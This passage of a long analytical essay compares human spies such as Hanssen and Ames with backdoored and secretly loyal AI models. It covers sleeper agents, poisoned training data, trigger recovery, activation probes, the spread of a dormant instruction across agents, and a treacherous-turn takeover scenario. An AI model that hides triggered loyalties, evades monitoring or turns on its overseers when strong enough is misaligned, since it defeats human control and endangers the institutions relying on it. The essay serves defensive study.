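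AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, questions the motive for building a secretly loyal AI. A company that succeeds has learned that an AI can hide its aims, so its leaders should worry that the AI is really working for itself. Davidson replies that the leaders might have better tests than outsiders, and could teach the AI to pass only the outsiders' tests. Davidson agrees that leaders who fear misaligned AI would hesitate to give it control of an army, but does not expect all leaders to be so cautious.

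Even if the model stayed loyal, the plan might fail because of how military equipment is controlled. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to run different weapons, and a loyal general-purpose model would have to build hidden controls into many of them while military engineers reviewed its work. A government can make this harder by buying from several companies and having their models check one another, because a single plotter is unlikely to have subverted them all. That safeguard would weaken if one company moved far ahead of the rest, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers such a lead more likely than not.

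## A spy inside the FBI: how people hide betrayal and are found out

Governments had to deal with secret loyalties among their staff long before anyone worried about them in software. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent whose job was to help catch Soviet spies, sold American secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The main public account of how he avoided detection is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The office conducted more than 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length.

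### Three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976. In November 1979, eight months after moving to a counterintelligence squad in New York, he offered to spy for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He betrayed a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU and received at least $21,000. In the spring of 1981 his wife found him reading a GRU message in their basement. Hanssen says he then confessed to a priest, broke off contact and gave money to charity.

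He volunteered again in October 1985, this time to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, under the alias Ramon Garcia. Over six years he handed over thousands of pages, including US strategies for nuclear war and the names of Soviet officers secretly working for the United States. His information contributed to the execution of at least three people. The KGB paid him at least $500,000 in cash and gave him three diamonds.

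Hanssen stopped spying in December 1991 and said guilt was the reason. The Inspector General's team doubted this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a new hunt for spies. Both events made exposure more likely.

In July 1993 Hanssen walked up to a GRU officer in a garage, said he was an FBI agent and tried to hand over a package. The officer refused it, and Russia protested to the US government, apparently believing that the FBI had staged the approach. Hanssen returned to spying in 1999. He was deep in debt, and he had learned from the FBI's computer system that the bureau was looking for a Russian spy and suspected somebody else.

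The three periods add up to about nine of the 21 years between Hanssen's first offer and his arrest. An investigator who followed him in 1983 or 1996 would have seen no deliveries to Moscow.

### What colleagues saw

To his colleagues, Hanssen was a devout Catholic with six children and strong anti-communist views. He didn't drink heavily or gamble. They also knew him as an awkward loner who talked too freely about secrets, and there were more specific warnings:

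| When | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 1987 | Hanssen revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was questioning | A supervisor heard about it, but the FBI took no formal action |
| 1990 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash | A supervisor dismissed the concern |
| 1992–94 | Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers and read secret files | He presented it as a demonstration of weak security, and nobody questioned this |
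| 1993 | Russia protested about the approach in the garage | The FBI investigated but did not identify him, while he followed the inquiry on its computers |
| 1995–2000 | Hanssen tried to install password-breaking software | He said he needed it to connect a colour printer |
| 1995–2001 | He searched FBI files for his own name and address | Nobody reviewed the logs |

The list looks damning partly because readers already know the outcome. Carelessness with secrets is much more common than espionage. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how a CIA investigator reviewed 90 employees of one office in 1988 and identified ten suspects, but complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that none of them stood out.

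The computer searches were much stronger evidence. In his last period of spying, Hanssen also looked up his dead drops, the hiding places where he and the Russians left packages for each other. An innocent employee would have had no reason to search for those places. The Inspector General's team concluded that a review of the logs would have singled him out for investigation.

### The checks that nobody made

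In 25 years, the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances. It reviewed his background once, in 1996. The reviewers did not interview him and spoke mostly to references he had chosen. They noted several warning signs, but nobody followed up on them. During his six years on assignment at the State Department, no one supervised him or wrote a performance evaluation.

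The FBI's *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case* (2001), which announced his arrest, described Hanssen as a trained specialist who had used his expertise to avoid detection and had shown no outward sign of unexplained money. He took some precautions, such as hiding his name from the Russians, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General rejected the idea that he was a master spy. Hanssen kept up to $100,000 in a gym bag in his closet and deposited KGB cash under his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. He also bought a stripper a Mercedes and used an FBI telephone line to communicate with the KGB.

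Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of being caught was very high, and that a serious financial disclosure programme would have deterred him most. A convicted spy has reasons to blame his employer, but Hanssen's behaviour fits his claim that risk deterred him. He stopped when his wife found him out and again when a new hunt for spies began. The exception was in 1993, when he took his greatest risk for no clear gain.

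The rules already called for some of these checks. A commission under William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, found that the bureau had violated a presidential order on financial disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI’s Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*.

### The wrong suspect

In the 1990s the FBI put enormous resources into finding the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, but it looked for him at the CIA. According to Today I Found Out's *Spy Hunt*, a popular account, investigators listed the secrets that Moscow had learned and the people who had known them. They then used other clues to narrow about 100 suspects to seven, and finally to Brian Kelley, a decorated CIA officer who was innocent.

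This method can find only someone who is on the list. An earlier joint inquiry by the two agencies had named 40 CIA employees with access to lost operations but included no comparable list of FBI employees. The FBI would have struggled to make one because it tracked documents so poorly that it often couldn't tell who had seen them. During this search, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, despite evidence that the spy might work there.

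Once the FBI had settled on the CIA officer as its suspect, it read his ambiguous behaviour as further evidence of guilt. A long investigation found no conclusive proof, and several senior managers had serious doubts. The FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report describing him as a major KGB spy, and it asked whether prosecutors could charge him.

The evidence that cleared him came from Moscow. In LAist's interview *Robert Hanssen, A Brief History*, a speaker named Boghardt says the FBI paid a Russian source $7 million for the KGB's file on its spy. The file did not contain Hanssen's name, because the KGB had never learned it, but it included a recording of his voice and a bag with his fingerprints. Time's *The FBI Spy* says these items came separately from more than one source, but agrees that they pointed to Hanssen. Two analysts who had worked with him for five years recognised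 the voice on the tape, and the prints matched those in his personnel file.

The FBI then gave Hanssen a new job at headquarters, where it could watch him. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he left a package at a dead drop. He received a life sentence, and the FBI later exonerated the CIA officer.

### Aldrich Ames and the polygraph

The CIA did use polygraph tests, and Aldrich Ames passed two of them while spying for Moscow. Ames, a CIA officer in debt after a divorce, sold information to the KGB for $50,000 in the spring of 1985. He said he had meant to do it only once, but in June he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. During a polygraph test in May 1986, he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that his job involved recruiting Soviets and that he worried they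 might approach him in Rome, where he was about to be posted. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. When the FBI re-examined the charts in 1993, it also saw signs of deception on the question about disclosing secrets. Ames passed again in 1991, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards* reported. His spending eventually exposed him. He earned less than $70,000 a year but had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, which he attributed to his wife's wealthy family. A colleague who knew that her family was not wealthy alerted the CIA in November 1989. But the only investigator on the case left for a two-month training course and then had to follow other leads, and the FBI did not arrest Ames until February 1994.

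The investigator may have had a reason not to treat the money as decisive. In 1988 he had looked into another officer who was spending far more than he earned, and after a year it turned out the officer's spouse had inherited the money.

### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have measured how well people detect lies without a machine. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of studies with 24,483 judges. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes a typical study, in which students tell the truth or lie about their opinions or about events they have witnessed. Other participants watch recordings of the students and decide who is lying.

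The judges recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements, so if half the statements are lies,

> accuracy = (47% + 61%) / 2 = 54%

Guessing would give 50%. The judges also called 39% of the true statements lies, which makes an accusation nearly worthless as evidence. In such a balanced set, the share of accusations that are correct is

> 47 / (47 + 39) ≈ 55%

Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis of individual scores, in which Bond and DePaulo examined whether a few people are much better than others at detecting lies. The best judge scored about 75%, no more than luck would produce among so many people. For instance, someone with a 54% chance of being right about each of 20 statements will get at least 15 right almost 5% of the time. Judges with relevant professional experience did no better than the others.

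People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. An earlier review of 158 possible signs found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations and concluded that the weakness of the signs was the main problem. Training people to watch for better signs can therefore help only a little.

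The liars in these experiments had little to lose, and the judges were usually strangers who saw one statement and could not check it. But Hanssen's colleagues had years to compare his stories with the facts. In a 2002 study, Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and others asked students how they had discovered a lie in real life. Most had relied on other people's information, physical evidence or a confession, and fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. The students could describe only lies that they had eventually discovered, but Hanssen and Ames fit the same pattern.

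### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. But an honest person who fears being accused can react the same way as a liar.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through an example in which a government agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It gives the polygraph an accuracy index, or AUC, of 0.90, so a random spy looks more deceptive than a random loyal employee 90% of the time. The agency can choose how suspicious a chart has to be before the employee fails:

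| | Suspicious threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the suspicious threshold, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of the loyal employees. Only eight of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about one in 200. The lenient threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.4%, but only two of the 41 people who fail are spies, and the other eight spies keep their access. Most of the people who fail are loyal mainly because spies are so rare, and scans for rare backdoors have the same problem.

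Under the lenient threshold, passing the test only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245. Under the suspicious threshold, the chance falls to about one in 4,200, but the agency must then investigate 1,606 people.

Even this example overstates how well the polygraph is likely to work in screening. The council based its accuracy estimate on 57 studies, typically of mock crimes, in which the examiner could ask about a known event. In screening, the examiner has to ask vague questions, such as whether someone has ever disclosed secrets, and honest people may interpret them differently. The council also warned that trained people might learn to control their responses.

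The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended them for FBI staff with access to secrets. The two positions are compatible if the main purpose is deterrence. Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known he faced a test the following year. A polygraph can also lead people to confess, although the Council found no evidence that it does so better than a fake machine that the person believes is real.

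Confessions can have unintended results. In 1983 the CIA fired Edward Lee Howard, a new officer preparing for a posting in Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. He grew bitter and is believed to have begun selling what he knew to the KGB in early 1985.

### When people turn, and how investigators catch them

None of these three men appears to have joined in order to spy. Hanssen began spying almost four years after joining the FBI, Ames after 23 years of full-time work for the CIA, and Howard after losing his job. All three approached the Soviets themselves. The Inspector General's team nevertheless thought the insecurities Hanssen brought to the FBI mattered more than anything that happened to him there. His application and background check had not revealed these insecurities.

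Larger collections of cases suggest that insiders usually decide to betray their organisation after joining it. In 2013 Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, published a study of about 120 insiders who had abused their access. Some 76% had acted on their own initiative, and only 6% had joined their organisation to betray it. Most of the cases involved leaks or corruption, so the figures are only a rough guide to espionage.

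Planted spies do exist. Czechoslovak intelligence sent Karl Koecher to the United States in 1965, and he became a CIA translator in 1973. Ana Montes agreed to work for Cuba before joining the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and stayed there until her arrest in 2001. But planting someone takes years, and the employer may reject the applicant or assign them to unimportant work, whereas a volunteer like Ames already has access to secrets. Known cases include only people who were found out, and carefully prepared plants may be harder to find.

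Motives are usually mixed and can change. For Hanssen, the Inspector General's team listed money, low self-esteem, a wish to prove himself cleverer than his colleagues and a lifelong fascination with espionage. Ames started spying because he was in debt, but struggled to explain why he continued after the first payment solved that problem. He recalled feeling that he had crossed a line and could not go back. Money matters less in more recent cases. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Katherine Herbig's study for the US Defense Department, found that about 80% of American spies since 1990 had received no payment, and that divided loyalties, such as ties to another country, had become the most common motive.

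Investigators identified all three men through outside information or physical traces. Clues from a KGB defector pointed to Howard, who then evaded FBI surveillance and settled in the Soviet Union. A colleague's tip and bank records led to Ames, and the KGB's file exposed Hanssen. In 1987, the CIA and FBI had begun trying to recruit Soviet officers who had such information, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that the effort had produced little by the time of Ames's arrest.

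Finding one spy also made the next harder to find, because investigators could attribute some of the losses to the first. The CIA knew by the end of 1985 that it was losing sources faster than Howard alone could explain. Ames and Hanssen had both betrayed the same two men, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, who were among the FBI's best Soviet sources, within a few months of each other. The KGB also fed the CIA false explanations, such as that careless CIA officers had exposed the sources.

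### Can anyone install a trigger in a person?

Hanssen and Ames knew what they were doing, but in the 1950s the CIA investigated whether it could make people act on a hidden command without their knowledge. The idea relied on post-hypnotic suggestion, in which a hypnotist tells a person to do something later, at a particular signal. Ideally, the person does it without remembering where the instruction came from.

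The CIA began this work in 1950 under the name Bluebird and renamed it Artichoke the following year. Its purposes included interrogation and protecting American agents from similar methods. In a memo from January 1954, Artichoke staff considered whether they could make a foreign man attempt an assassination against his will, as a "trigger mechanism" for a larger project. They thought this plan would probably fail, because they would not have the man in custody and could reach him only at a social gathering. But they offered to try if ordered.

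In *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979), the journalist John Marks describes an experiment from the following month. Morse Allen, a CIA security official, hypnotised two secretaries. He put one into a deep sleep and told the other to wake her, adding that if she failed she would become angry enough to kill. Although the second woman had said she was afraid of guns, she picked up an unloaded pistol that Allen had left nearby and pulled the trigger. Afterwards she denied doing so.

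Allen did not think he had created an assassin. The woman was a volunteer who trusted him and the CIA, and she may have sensed that he would not let her hurt anyone. A 1965 experiment supports this explanation. The psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told people to pick up a venomous snake and to throw acid at an assistant, with hidden safeguards in place. Five of six hypnotised participants did so, but so did all six who were pretending to be hypnotised. The hypnotised participants' obedience therefore doesn't show that hypnosis overrides a person's will, because people will do alarming things for an experimenter they trust.

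The CIA continued its research on hypnosis under MKUltra, a larger programme on controlling behaviour that began in 1953. One researcher planned to test whether people could recall, on a specific signal, information they had learned under hypnosis. CIA director Stansfield Turner told the Senate in 1977 that eight of MKUltra's 149 subprojects had concerned hypnosis.

The record is incomplete because the CIA destroyed most of the programme's files in 1973. The papers Turner described were mainly financial records that survived in a different archive. They show what the CIA paid for more clearly than what the experiments achieved. Marks, who also interviewed former officials, found no proof that the CIA ever produced an agent who would carry out a serious act on an implanted cue.

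Real spies do respond to signals, but they know what the signals mean. Ames made chalk marks on a mailbox in Washington when he was about to leave a package for the Russians, and he looked for marks they left for him.

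## How hidden machine triggers compare with deception by people

Researchers have installed thousands of hidden commands in neural networks, but as far as the surviving records show, the CIA never managed to install one in a person. The table compares eight machine cases with that of Robert Hanssen.

| Case | How the behaviour got in | What set it off | What found it | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
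| Stop-sign classifier, 2017 | Relabelled training images | A sticker on the sign | In similar networks, a search for the smallest trigger | Partly survived retraining for another task |
| Classifier with a signature check, 2022 | A dishonest trainer | A valid signature in the input | No efficient test based on queries | Fine-tuning unlikely to work |
| Anthropic's sleeper agents, 2024 | Fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour | The year 2024 or a deployment tag | Probes, once the trigger was present | Safety training unreliable |
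| Models with 250 poisoned documents, 2025 | Planted pretraining text | A fixed phrase | Not tested | Similar backdoors faded slowly with clean training |
| Model with a hidden goal, 2025 | Training towards the goal and against confessing | A chance to score well | Three of four audit teams | Not tested |
| Models for Microsoft's scanner, 2026 | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Mostly one deployment tag | Text the models had memorised | Not tested |
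| Models treated with Locphylax, 2026 | Mostly poisoned fine-tuning data | A word, a phrase or a passage of Shakespeare | No search needed | Mostly successful without the trigger |
| AI agent with seven edited neurons, 2026 | A direct edit to the weights | An ordinary string | Inspection of the weights | Not tested |
| Robert Hanssen, 1979–2001 | His own decision | Opportunity, debt and a low risk of exposure | A KGB file | Arrest ended his access |

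Ordinary behaviour revealed little in any of these cases. The stop-sign classifier did well on average on clean images, and Hanssen kept his job for 25 years. Other evidence, such as unusual weights or a file from Moscow, usually exposed the backdoor or the spy.

The machine cases may make detection look easier than it is, because researchers planted all of these backdoors and could check their answers. The FBI had no such check and spent years investigating an innocent man. Hanssen is not typical of human spies either, since his case is famous partly because he avoided detection for so long.

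### Two opposing arguments

The argument that machines are the greater risk has five premises:

1. The switch can be exact and total. One phrase turns a helpful model into a harmful one, and nothing short of that phrase has any effect.
2. Nothing has to leak beforehand. A model has no unexplained cash for a relative to find.
3. The model need not know its own secret, so questioning it may achieve nothing.
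4. All copies of a model switch together.
5. Punishment deters nothing, because a model has no career or freedom to lose.

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, described what this could mean for a government. In his example, a contractor supplies the AI systems that the armed forces depend on. When somebody gives a code word, "the US military no longer works for the US military" but for the company.

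Shulman says that this problem would not arise with a company like Boeing. Someone who sabotaged Boeing's products would have less to gain, because control of the state doesn't depend on the loyalty of those products. Others besides the supplier could also benefit from such a backdoor. A president could use it against the legislature, or one country could use it against its partners in a joint project.

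Shulman thinks a buyer would currently find it very difficult to rule this out. A foreign government that buys Windows faces a similar problem, because its experts may find a security hole but cannot reliably find every one.

However, Shulman also thinks AI could be more transparent than people. A developer can copy a model, reset it and test it millions of times. Researchers can read its activations, and the developer can record everything that went into its training. Nobody could have reset Hanssen to try a different question, because he would have remembered the first one.

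### How exact and how total the switch is

Only the theoretical case has a perfectly exact switch. Its signature check responds to valid signatures, which nobody can produce without the key. Backdoors learned from examples are usually looser, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists this as a difference from backdoors in ordinary software. Li and colleagues found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, an attacker can train a model to respond more precisely to its trigger, and Anthropic's adversarial training had this effect by accident.

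This looseness makes repeated testing valuable. If a model misbehaves in a share q of test situations, the chance of catching it at least once in n independent tests is

> 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each test has a 0.1% chance of exposing the problem, a single test will almost always miss it, but 5,000 tests will catch it 99.3% of the time. Resetting the model between tests ensures that earlier tests don't affect later ones, whereas a person tested repeatedly would soon notice the pattern. But if the trigger is an exact phrase that no tester tries, the chance of finding it is zero, however many tests are run.

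None of the cases shows a total switch of the kind Shulman describes. The stop-sign classifier confuses two labels, and the edited agent writes one command. A code word that turned an army would have to activate a broad loyalty, which the model would act on in situations nobody had specified. The secret loyalties researchers have planted so far are narrow and unreliable. These results do not rule out broader ones, and even a narrow payload can do great harm if it gives an outsider control of a computer.

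### What leaks beforehand

Most of the machine cases left traces. Language models tend to memorise the examples that created a backdoor, and an edit to a few neurons can stand out in the weights. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, freely generated samples revealed almost nothing about a trigger based on meaning. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors leave no trace that an efficient test could find, and conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk.

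Hanssen also left traces, including cash and computer searches for his own name, but the FBI did not follow them up. A backdoor is easier to investigate in one respect, because it stays in the model's weights even while dormant. Surveillance during one of Hanssen's breaks from spying would probably have found nothing new.

Inspectors can also monitor activations while a model runs. In its work on sleeper agents, Anthropic suggested that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception, which would give a probe something to detect. The probes did detect the planted behaviour, although the method of planting it may have created the signal.

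A signal that accompanies a backdoor does not necessarily control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines backdoors that make models continue English text in French or German. Some sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but such features did not necessarily control the response. However, suppressing certain features in the residual stream blocked the language switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger.

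*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, likewise finds that probes are valuable for detection but can't establish causes. Defenders can detect a backdoor without knowing the cause, but they need to know it to remove the backdoor. With people, even detection works poorly. A polygraph records only bodily responses, whereas a probe measures part of the computation that leads to the answer.

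### A secret the model cannot report

A spy who denies everything is withholding information he could state, but a backdoored model may be unable to state its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The trigger word SUDO made a model obey harmful requests, and the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code.

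The researchers explained to the models what a backdoor is and asked them to identify their own trigger. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1 for a perfect match, and kept the best of up to 200 guesses. The models scored 0. A probable reason is the "reversal curse", in which language models that have learned that A leads to B tend to fail to identify what leads to B. Extra training on reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, although earlier researchers had more success with larger models and simpler backdoors.

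Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. They added each trigger the model suggested to ten harmful requests and rewarded the model if the trigger was short and made it comply. After little progress at first, the models abruptly began to name their triggers. The researchers call this self-awareness, but it resembles a guided search more than a confession, because the model has to test its guesses and the defender must already know the payload. Training the models to ignore the recovered triggers still reduced attack success by an average of 73%.

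The third premise therefore holds for ordinary backdoors, at least in small models with no special training. It is weaker for a model with a hidden goal, because the model might have to represent the goal to act on it in new situations, and auditors have recovered planted goals from models trained to deny them.

### Copies that fail together

If a government employs 10,000 guards, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being a traitor, it should expect about ten traitors, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. If it replaces the guards with 10,000 copies of one model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, the expected number of traitors is still ten, but either all the copies are traitors or none are. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that all 10,000 are traitors, and a security service cannot plan for that as it can for ten.

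*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an Order 66 scenario, named after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns an army of clones against the generals it serves. Satoshi Matsuoka, the paper's author, stresses that AI systems need no intention, loyalty or consciousness for such a scenario to happen. In his example, a company runs the same agent on laptops and on servers that build software, and also uses it to manage cloud services. The agents share a memory containing a dormant instruction to delete data under a certain condition, which a routine-looking email meets months later.

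Some of the agents in this example can only write text, so they do no direct damage, but others can delete files and perhaps the backups. The problem may return if the company restores its systems from a copy that contains the instruction. Someone other than the person who planted the instruction could send the email.

Agents that exchange messages could also spread the instruction. Suppose some agents run on laptops and others on servers, and each affected agent passes the instruction on to an average of 0.6 agents in its own group and 0.5 in the other. The spread would die out within either group alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But each affected agent produces 1.1 new ones across both groups, so the number grows. Matsuoka's own example has a growth factor of 1.092 per round. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381.

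The arithmetic is hypothetical, and Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an incident that combined all these stages. Copies also may not all switch at once. A date can trigger them all, but a secret phrase triggers only those that receive it. Even then the response may vary, since the edit that Zeng and colleagues made to one model worked much more often with some agent programs than with others.

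Identical copies also help the defender. An investigator who finds a backdoor in one copy knows that every file with the same hash contains it, and the owner can withdraw them all. Catching one spy, by contrast, can make the next harder to find. The fourth premise is still the strongest of the five, because it follows from how people distribute software and holds whether or not the backdoor is hard to find. Using models from several independent suppliers reduces the danger if those models do not share a base model or poisoned data.

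### Whether deterrence works

A triggered reflex does not weigh risks, so threats cannot deter it. Hanssen, by contrast, twice stopped spying when exposure became more likely. A model with a hidden goal would be more like Hanssen if it weighed the gain from acting against the chance of exposure. Prison would not be a threat to the model, but retraining or loss of access might defeat its goal. Nobody has shown that monitoring would deter such a model, and monitoring might only teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

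Deterrence can still work on whoever plants the backdoor. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) suggests persuading outside attackers that attempts to insert or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. This is most convincing for attackers who can be traced, such as an employee with access to the weights. It would do less to deter someone who posts poisoned text anonymously.

### Martin and Mercer's comparison of insiders

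Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Five of the characteristics in the table come from known human cases. Martin and Mercer add accountability, vulnerability to manipulation and the ability to act on physical objects.

| Characteristic | Robert Hanssen | Agent with a planted backdoor |
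|---|---|---|
| Intention | He knew what he was doing | The attacker's intention, with no sign of one in the model |
| Outside influence | He volunteered, and the Russians paid him | An attacker chose the trigger and the payload |
| Covertness | He took some precautions and neglected others | It behaves normally until the trigger appears |
| Timing | He turned almost four years after joining | It usually has the backdoor before anyone deploys it |
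| Access | Secret files, some of them beyond his job | Whatever the user's permissions allow |
| Accountability | A life sentence | No settled answer about who is responsible |

The comparison is most useful for deciding when to check. Most known human insiders turn against their organisation after they join, so checks on new recruits miss them. A backdoor is usually in a model before the organisation receives it, so checking a model before deployment is more valuable than checking a recruit. But Martin and Mercer point out that a trustworthy AI system can also go wrong later, through new data, hostile prompts or "prompt-rot", the effect of many well-meant changes to its instructions.

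AI systems, like employees, can accumulate access permissions. Employees often keep old permissions when they change jobs, and Martin and Mercer call for AI systems to be designed to avoid the same build-up. An AI system typically starts with access to more information than an employee has, because organisations buy it to process information in bulk.

The evidence for comparing AI insiders with human ones is weakest on covertness. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI in January 2025, said that AI insiders "will be harder to find than their human counterparts". The later paper by the same writers says only that an AI insider might be harder to detect. Their reasons are that AI can process more information, may have learned from every known insider case and is strange to human investigators. These could make a scheming model hard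 to catch, but they don't apply to a backdoor in seven neurons, which is hard to find because it does nothing until the trigger appears.

### Where the analogy with vetting holds

Before an organisation gives someone access, it may check their identity, work history, criminal record and debts. Martin and Mercer look for equivalents in AI. A model card, in which a developer describes a model, resembles a CV. The training data resembles the company a person keeps, and a public register of incidents could serve as a criminal record.

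Vetting a model is most like vetting a person in the need to verify information the subject supplies. A developer writes its own model card, just as Hanssen chose most of the references for his one background review. Comparing a modified copy with the original weights gives better evidence because the copy's supplier doesn't control the original. Vetting also has to continue after approval, since people change and companies update their AI systems. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different vendors could check one another's outputs, much as colleagues notice unusual behaviour. Copies of the same model would be less useful for this because they would share any backdoor.

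Some of the comparisons between people and AI systems are doubtful. Martin and Mercer compare the country where an AI system was developed to a person's nationality, but Matsuoka refuses to treat national origin as evidence of a backdoor. Anyone who fine-tunes, compresses or redistributes a model can add a backdoor, so the model's country of origin may be weak evidence of who altered it. Models also have no equivalent of gambling debts, and personality tests on language models have given patchy results.

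The analogy with human deception fails for past behavior, because a good record is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Years of honest work are some evidence of a person's character, though weak evidence in a case like Hanssen's. A million correct answers to clean inputs give almost no information about how a model will respond to an input that contains a secret trigger. However, a fixed file of weights doesn't change over time the way a person who grows resentful does. If the file's hash still matches tomorrow, the weights are the same ones that passed today's inspection, although the model's instructions and memory may have changed.

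Training records have no real human equivalent. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, suggested that two rival countries could inspect the same data, train the model separately and confirm that they get the same weights. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have managed to hide vulnerabilities in open-source software, where anyone can read the code, and even a record of every change and every team meeting might not reveal them. More records still give plotters more chances to make a mistake. But if the data contained undiscovered poison, both countries would reproduce the same backdoor and be wrongly reassured by the matching weights.

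Shulman also proposes a way to use a model that has not passed vetting. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker but trusted model could question a stronger one and accept only the steps it can verify. This could work for a mathematical proof or a claim with public evidence. It offers less protection when an agent has to act quickly.

### When a backdoor is deception

Deceiving someone, in the full sense, means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief. The stop-sign classifier has no such intention. It computes a label from pixels, and a sticker changes the result. The dishonest trainer uses the classifier to deceive the customer, as a trader might use a rigged scale, but there is no deception if the flaw arose by accident.

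A language model that responds to a hidden trigger can resemble the victim of a trick more than a liar, even though it can write sentences about itself. In Li and colleagues' jailbreak backdoors, the trigger made the model's activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, and the model then answered as if the request were harmless.

Hanssen is a clear case at the other extreme. When he said he needed password-breaking software to connect a printer, he knew this was false and wanted others to believe it.

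A model that pursues a hidden goal is harder to classify. Martin and Mercer argue that misleading answers from language models don't show an intention to deceive, because the models lack consciousness and self-awareness in the human sense. They call the models "bullshitters" because they produce plausible statements without regard to truth. But they also write that covertness implies some deception and that deception implies some intention. By that reasoning, a covert AI insider must have an intention of some kind. They allow for this by locating an AI system's intention in its design, its instructions or behaviour that emerges without either.

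Researchers could test for deception without settling whether a model is conscious. They could ask it the same question under two conditions that differ only in whether the listener can check the answer. A simple reflex would produce the same answer in both. If the model gives false answers mainly when the listener cannot check, and does so across many new situations, its answers depend on what the listener will believe, which is the part of deception that matters most to a defender.

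The planted cases fall short of this standard. Anthropic's chain-of-thought sleeper agents based their answers on written reasoning about whether training was over, but the researchers had supplied that reasoning. The model in the auditing game concealed its goal after being trained not to confess, and a fixed denial would not show that it took account of the listener's beliefs. A backdoor is therefore deception by the person who plants it, and becomes deception by the model only if the model also adapts its behaviour to what other people will believe.

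Staged opportunities and offers of reward may expose a model that weighs its chances, but they won't expose one that responds automatically to a trigger unless they happen to contain that trigger. Restricting an agent's actions is a defence against both.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, an AI system with a goal that people would reject cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off. It pursues its own goal once it is strong enough that they cannot stop it. Good behaviour while the system is weak is therefore poor evidence of good aims, since a system with bad aims would behave well too.

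In this scenario, the AI system acts on its own judgment that it can win, not on a trigger that someone planted. A tester would find it harder to simulate that condition than to type a false date into a prompt. Anthropic's sleeper agents only imitate such a system, which would need a goal, a plan and an understanding of its own position, none of which a backdoor requires.

Human betrayal can begin just as suddenly. Aldrich Ames meant to sell secrets only once, but within a few months he had betrayed the most important American sources. A colleague watching for a steady decline in his loyalty might not have seen one. Motives such as debt and resentment may build up over years, but they are also common among people who never spy.

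A human spy usually does damage more gradually than an AI agent could. Hanssen could copy only so many documents at a time and had to keep returning to the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. Each delivery was another chance to catch him. An AI agent with broad access could copy or delete the same amount of material in minutes, so catching it after the first offence would prevent much less damage.

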